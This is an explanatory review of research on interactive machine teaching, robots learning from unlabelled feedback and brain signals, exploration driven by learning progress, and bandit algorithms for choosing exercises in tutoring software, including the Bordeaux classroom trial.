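Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, worked out how a wrong model of the learner affects teaching in a very simple case, where the learner has to estimate an average. Suppose the target is a rent of $1,000 and the learner gives its starting guess the same weight as one example. A teacher who believes the guess is $800 shows a rent of $1,200, so that the learner will average the two and arrive at $1,000. If the guess was really $600, the learner arrives at $900. The teacher thinks the learner has reached the target and shows $1,000 from then on, so the error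 falls from $100 to $67 to $50 but never reaches zero. A teacher who asked for the learner's estimate after the first example would hear $900 and show $1,200 again, which would bring the estimate to exactly $1,000.

They tested this on 62 engineering students, who had to guess the average rent of a one-bedroom flat in an unnamed American city. Each student saw one example per round, for up to 30 rounds. The software chose examples for one group using every guess and for another using only the first three guesses, while a third group saw random rents. The group whose examples were based on every guess had significantly smaller errors than either of the others after 8 rounds and after 30. Using only the first three guesses was not much better than showing random rents. The software presented its examples as real rents, although it had calculated them to move each student's guess towards the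 target. That may be harmless in an experiment, but it would be a poor way to teach students who might check the examples.

Teaching a class is also harder because the same lesson has to suit learners who start in different places. In *No Learner Left Behind*, Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017) derived how many examples a teacher needs to bring even the worst student within a given error. For learners who estimate an average, this number depends on how far apart their starting guesses are, not on the number of students. If the guesses span $200, each student gives the starting guess the weight of four examples, and everyone must end within $10 of the target, the whole class needs 36 examples by their formula. If the teacher splits the students into eight groups with similar guesses, each group needs one example, for a total of eight, compared with 100 for teaching 100 students separately.

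Tasks with many steps are harder to teach to several learners at once. Melo and Lopes proved in 2021 that one demonstration, however long, cannot in general teach two learners whose best policies differ. On the six-square floor with a ledge between A and B, a person should step right from A and a robot on wheels should go down, so no single example at A suits both. Melo and Lopes's SplitTeach method shows all the learners the examples they share, then gives each learner the rest separately. In simulations with random MDPs, it taught two learners perfectly with about 30% fewer examples than separate lessons. The paper's table shows savings in five of six scenarios, though the text reports no saving in two of those. The teacher must still know every learner's model.

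Guerra, whose full surname is Guerra de Azevedo, returned to unknown learners in a doctoral thesis that Melo and Lopes supervised, *Interactive machine teaching with unknown human learners* (Azevedo, 2024). In three user studies, individuals and classes learned estimation tasks, with each class taught either as a whole or as groups with similar prior knowledge. For classification, the thesis proposes asking learners how much weight they give each feature. The software uses the answers to estimate which examples a learner has already seen, then picks the example that should reduce future errors most. Guerra tested this method in simulation and with people, on food literacy and images of breast cancer. In all the studies, the interactive methods taught faster than the alternatives.

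For tasks with many steps, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the methods of 2012 and 2019 for using no feedback from the learner. In a driving simulator, their teacher chose each demonstration based on an estimate of the learner's current policy. It did almost as well as a teacher with complete knowledge of the learner. But estimating the policy took many sample drives from every starting point, more than a human student would tolerate.

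Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2024), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, cut the learner's feedback to one drive per round. The teacher doesn't know how the learner updates its beliefs. In each round, it chooses a road, watches the learner drive there, and uses IRL to infer what the learner currently values. It then demonstrates a drive that is unlikely under the learner's policy but likely under the right one. Here the teacher uses active learning to pick the informative question, much as the learner did in 2009.

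Zayanov and colleagues ran the method 16 times with simulated learners on 40 short roads containing hazards such as stones, other cars and pedestrians. It needed 19 rounds on average to bring the learner's loss, the value it missed by not driving optimally, down to 1. Random demonstrations took 36 rounds, and a teacher with full knowledge of the learner's policy took 11. A teacher that watched the learner on random roads, instead of choosing which roads to watch, needed 25. The advantage of choosing roads nearly disappeared at a stricter target of 0.5, which took 46 rounds with chosen roads and 49 with random ones. A version with unmodified algorithms took 54 rounds to reach a loss of 1, longer than random demonstrations, because it treated all the past drives as evidence of one fixed policy while the learner kept changing. The researchers did not test set cover because an earlier study had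 found it no better than random demonstrations on these roads.

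## Unknown feedback signals, exploration and tutoring software

The methods described so far depend on a model supplied in advance. The 2009 learner is given the meaning of the demonstrator's answers, and the 2012 teacher is given a model of how the learner infers rewards. Lopes and his colleagues also worked on problems where no such model is available, and tried to estimate from data what the earlier methods had assumed. For example, a robot may receive feedback in unfamiliar words, or explore a place where the amount of exploration needed isn't known in advance. Tutoring software may have to teach a child without a model of how that child learns.

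### Feedback in words the robot does not know

A robot that learns from feedback usually has a fixed vocabulary of signals, or its user must first calibrate it using signals whose meanings are already known. The IRL learner in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) started with some signals whose meanings it was given and learned the meanings of new ones while it learned the task. In simulations, it learned despite noisy and ambiguous feedback, and active learning shortened the training.

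Jonathan Grizou, a doctoral student of Lopes and Oudeyer at INRIA, then dropped the assumption that the robot knows in advance what the signals mean. As Grizou explains in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, the method relies on people using the same signal to mean the same thing while they guide a robot towards one goal. The robot has a list of candidate tasks. For each candidate, it works out what every signal would have meant if that were the task, and it favours the candidate that makes the signals most consistent.

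Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped corridor in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014). The robot knows that its goal is one end of the bar, but not which end. Suppose the person wants the left end and says "dog" after a correct move and "cat" after a wrong one. The robot makes eight moves, four along the bar and four in the trunk.

| Moves | Word heard | Meaning if the goal is left | Meaning if the goal is right |
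|---|---|---|---|
| 2 left | dog | correct | wrong |
| 2 right | cat | wrong | correct |
| 2 up | dog | correct | correct |
| 2 down | cat | wrong | wrong |

If the goal is on the left, "dog" always means "correct". If the goal is on the right, "dog" means "correct" half the time and "wrong" the other half.

The method measures consistency by predicting each signal from all the others. A simplified version for words looks at the other signals with the same meaning. It counts how many were the same word, adds 1, and divides by the number of those signals plus 2. Each of the eight words then has a probability of 4/5 under the left goal and 2/5 under the right goal. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives about 0.17 for the left goal and 0.0007 for the right, so the left goal is 256 times as likely.

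The four moves along the bar alone would have left the two goals tied. If the goal is on the left, "dog" means "correct", and if it is on the right, "dog" means "wrong". Both readings are consistent, and more moves along the bar would not show which is right. The four moves in the trunk alone would also leave a tie, because each word has the same meaning under both goals. The robot needs some moves that are judged the same under both goals to learn the words, and some that are judged differently to learn the goal.

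Two goals in opposite corners of an open grid are harder to tell apart, because a step towards one is a step away from the other. An extra action, in which the robot announces that it has arrived, can resolve this ambiguity. If the robot does this in the middle of the grid, it is wrong under either goal, so the person's reaction shows how they signal "wrong".

The 2009 rule for choosing questions would send the robot to the bar, where the best action depends on which candidate goal is correct, and never to the trunk. Grizou and colleagues therefore wrote a planner that accounts for uncertainty about the task and the signals together. They tested it with artificial signals on a 5 × 5 grid where any of the 25 squares could be the goal. It identified the goal in fewer steps than a planner that accounted only for uncertainty about the task. A robot that always acted on its current best guess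 rarely found the goal. Random moves worked fairly well because, on an open grid, they provide information about both the task and the signals.

Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer first demonstrated the method in 2013, in simulation with recorded speech. A robot arm had to work out which arrangement of cubes a person had in mind, and the person could say any two words for "correct" and "incorrect". Once the robot had identified one task, it could label everything it had heard, and it learned the next task much faster.

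### Steering a cursor with unlabelled brain signals

Brain-computer interfaces need such a method. When a person sees a device make a mistake, the brain produces an electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. This response differs between people, so a user normally spends 30 to 40 minutes calibrating the decoder before controlling the device.

Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tested an uncalibrated interface with eight people. Each watched a cursor make 500 moves on a 5 × 5 grid, which took about 50 minutes, and mentally judged each move as right or wrong. The system had to infer both the target and the meaning of the brain signals. The first target took 165 moves on average and later ones about 60. Across all participants, the cursor reached 55 correct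 targets and 12 wrong ones.

The researchers used the same recordings to simulate a standard system, which needed about 202 moves for calibration. It averaged 4.0 correct targets and 0.1 wrong ones per person, compared with 6.9 and 1.5 for the self-calibrating system. About 18% of the self-calibrating system's targets were therefore wrong, compared with about 2% of the standard system's. Iturrate and colleagues suggest that the new system had more chances to fail because it reached more targets, but that can't explain a higher proportion of failures. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the decoder is unreliable at first and that people may be confused when the cursor moves to gather information instead of heading for the target. The speed advantage would shrink in a longer session, because the standard system calibrates only once.

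The signals were also partly known in advance. To break ties between mirror-image targets, the researchers included an action that announced arrival and used the fact that brain responses to errors are stronger on average than responses to correct moves. That difference hints at which signal means "wrong", and a robot given arbitrary words would not have such a hint.

The larger assumption is that the true task is on the list. If it isn't, the robot will still settle on the candidate that looks most consistent and relabel all its past signals to match. A mild form of this problem occurred in the live experiment, where every wrong target put some wrong labels into the decoder's training data. More than 90% of the labels were right for every participant, but for three of the eight the decoder was about 8% less accurate than it would have been with the true labels. The method also assumes that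 the person judges every move by the best route to the goal and keeps the same goal throughout, so participants could not safely change their minds on the way to a target.

A complete list is easy to provide in some settings. In Grizou's *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019), it contains only the ten digits. A user enters a code by pressing a button to show whether the digit they have in mind is currently yellow or grey. At the harder levels the user decides which button means which colour, and the vault infers both the digit and the button colours. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) replaces the list with a reward function or a teacher's evaluations. Its robot learns from these and uses them to work out which action a gesture such as pointing left refers to.

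### Exploring where predictions are improving

A robot in an unfamiliar place has to decide when it knows each part well enough to stop testing it. R-MAX, a standard method, counts visits and treats every action in every state as if it earned the maximum reward until the robot has tried that action there m times. Another method, the Bayesian exploration bonus (BEB), adds a reward of β/(1 + c) after c visits. Both assume that each visit teaches the robot something and that somebody knows how many visits are enough. The number that guarantees success can exceed a million for each action in a problem with only ten states and five actions.

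In *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012), Lopes, Lang and colleagues replaced the count with ζ, an estimate of how much the latest visits improved the robot's predictions. The idea comes from research on intrinsic motivation, the tendency of people and animals to explore for its own sake. A learner that follows its own progress avoids both what it has already mastered and what is still too hard. In the paper's example, a household robot can't learn to repair a cupboard before it can handle tools.

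Suppose a robot has tried the same action 50 times on each of two squares. On the noisy square, it slid left about as often as right throughout. On the changed square, the robot went right 40 times, then left 10 times after somebody moved a piece of furniture. The BEB bonus is β/51 for both. R-MAX with a threshold of 40 would have stopped exploring both squares before the furniture moved.

To measure progress, the robot compares two models, one built from the first 40 visits and one from all 50. A model's loss, in bits, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On the noisy square, both models have a loss of 1 bit, so there is no progress and no reason to return. A robot that explored wherever its predictions were worst would keep going back to the noisy square. On the changed square, if each model adds one imaginary visit per outcome to its counts, the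 old model has a loss of 1.11 bits over all 50 visits and the new one 0.72. The progress is 0.38 bits, so the robot should return.

However, Lopes and colleagues define ζ slightly differently, as the old model's loss on the old data minus the new model's loss on all the data. They compute each loss by predicting every visit from the others. They treat the result as roughly equal to the comparison above, and on the noisy square it is. On the changed square, the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.75 bits, so progress is −0.71, and the robot would have less reason to explore where the world has changed.

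They also add a safety margin to ζ, equal to a constant α times the standard deviation of the individual losses. As printed, this margin does not shrink with more visits. If a square sends the robot one way 80% of the time and the other way 20%, the standard deviation settles at 0.8 bits. A version of R-MAX that stops exploring when ζ falls below a threshold would never stop unless the threshold were above 0.8α. The paper's proof of efficiency shows that the robot's model is accurate wherever the robot has stopped exploring, but not that the robot will stop after a reasonable number of visits.

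The experiments were more encouraging. The researchers compared R-MAX and BEB with versions that used ζ, over 20 runs on a map with 25 squares, some of them very noisy. When R-MAX had the right threshold for every square and BEB had the right prior, the ζ versions also found the best route, but took moderately more steps. When the thresholds and the prior were random, only the ζ versions found it. They also recovered after the researchers changed one square on the best route at step 900, while R-MAX and BEB did not. The random thresholds made the test hard for R-MAX, which would only have been slow if it had used a single high threshold everywhere.

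Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) tried to replicate this work in a paper with the same title. They reproduced the results only in part, because the original left out details of its protocol. They tried several interpretations of the text and tuned the parameters for each one.

In a separate commentary, *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a learner should explore more when its errors change in either direction, since a sudden rise in errors suggests that the task has changed. By this rule, the −0.71 on the changed square would be a reason to go back. People seem to behave this way. In an experiment cited in the commentary, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell again. Chartouny and colleagues add that researchers use many formulas for learning progress and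 have not agreed on a standard one. A designer who replaces visit counts with progress therefore still has to choose a formula.

### Choosing a pupil's next exercise

A tutor has a similar problem. An exercise teaches a child little if the child always gets it right or always gets it wrong. In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2015) treated the choice of exercise as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Here the machines are types of exercise, and the payout is the child's progress.

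Their simpler algorithm, ZPDES, measures progress as the success rate in the later half of the pupil's last d answers to a type of exercise, minus the rate in the earlier half. Suppose d is 8. A child who got one of four additions right and then three of four has a gain of 0.5. If the same child gets every counting exercise right and every subtraction wrong, both of those have a gain of zero. The software keeps a running weight w for each type, updated as

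w ← βw + ηr,

where r is the latest gain, and β and η set how fast old results fade. It usually picks types in proportion to their weights, but keeps a fraction γ of its choices for random exploration. If the weights equal the gains above and γ is 0.2, the child gets addition 87% of the time and the other two about 7% each.

Such a short record is a noisy measure of progress. A child who isn't improving, and gets half the answers right by chance, would show a gain of at least 0.5 about 14% of the time. Longer records would be more reliable but would take longer to show that a child has progressed.

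Pupils would also get frustrated if the software explored all exercises freely, so a teacher draws a graph showing which exercises should come before others. The software chooses only from exercises within the pupil's reach, a range psychologists call the zone of proximal development. ZPDES needs this graph and some thresholds for moving through it, but no model of what the pupil knows.

The other algorithm, RiARiT, does keep such a model. A teacher fills in a table with the level of each skill, from 0 to 1, that each exercise requires. If a pupil's estimated level in subtraction is 0.4 and the pupil solves an exercise that requires 0.7, the reward is 0.3, and the estimate rises by a fraction of that. A failure at the same exercise changes nothing, because a pupil at 0.4 is expected to fail it. A failure at an exercise that requires only 0.3 lowers the estimate.

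In simulations with 1,000 virtual pupils per group, RiARiT did better than an expert's sequence of exercises. ZPDES ended up doing about as well as the expert's sequence when every pupil could learn from every exercise. When some pupils couldn't use certain kinds of exercise, for example because they couldn't yet read the written prices, both algorithms did better than the expert's sequence, which left those pupils stuck.

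### What the Bordeaux trial measured

Clement and colleagues then tried the software with 400 children aged seven and eight in 11 schools around Bordeaux. The children learned to handle money by buying objects and giving change on a screen. The researchers divided each class into four groups. Three groups used the software for 40 minutes, each with a different method of choosing exercises (the expert's sequence, RiARiT or ZPDES), and the fourth did not use it. The table gives the average difficulty level that pupils reached in each type of exercise.

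| Type of exercise | Expert's sequence | RiARiT | ZPDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one object | 5.42 | 4.47 | 2.79 |
| Giving change for one object | 1.66 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Buying two objects | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Giving change for two objects | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Pupils with ZPDES went much further in the hardest type than pupils with the expert's sequence, and much less far in the easiest. For the two types in between, whether the difference was significant depended on the statistical test. The researchers conclude that ZPDES worked best in practice, although RiARiT had done better in simulation. They take this as a warning against using one set of parameters for all pupils.

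These levels partly reflect which exercises the software offered, since children could only succeed at the ones they were given. The expert's sequence spent much of the 40 minutes on buying single objects, and three quarters of the children in that group mastered the hardest level of that type. None of the ZPDES group did, but they may have been able to do those exercises. The software had moved them on to types where it measured faster progress.

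Tests a few days before and after the session could have shown which group learned more, but the published analysis pools all the children who used the software and compares them with those who did not. Among users who started at level 1 in buying one object, about 65% moved up. In the group without software, only 15% of the children at the two lowest levels improved on any type. The software taught the children something, but this comparison can't show that either algorithm taught more than the expert's sequence. The tests also left out giving change for two objects, where ZPDES had its clearest lead, because it was not on the curriculum for that age.

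Later evidence on tutoring software in general has a similar gap. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (Létourneau, Deslandes Martineau and Charland, 2025) covered 28 studies with 4,597 pupils. The effects on learning were generally positive, but weaker in comparisons with tutoring software that did not adapt intelligently, which are the comparisons that matter most for ZPDES.

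Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, combined automatic selection with pupils' own choices and reported gains in performance and motivation. Clément has since moved to EvidenceB, a Paris company whose MIA Seconde software offers French schools exercises in mathematics and French. Pupils completed two million exercises on it in November and December 2024, according to government figures in lea.fr's *MIA Seconde veut renforcer l’apprentissage des maths et du français*. Studies of its effect on learning were still under way.

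ZPDES still relies on the teacher's graph. *Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) adapts the algorithm to a graph of skills and looks for ways to discover that graph from data. ZPDES also treats recent success as a good sign of learning, which is doubtful when children forget. If a pupil's success rate falls, the gain becomes negative and the software offers that exercise less often, when the pupil may need it most. In 2018, Mu and colleagues combined ZPDES with a model of forgetting, which restored part of the pupil model that ZPDES had been designed to do without. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (2024) builds on their version.
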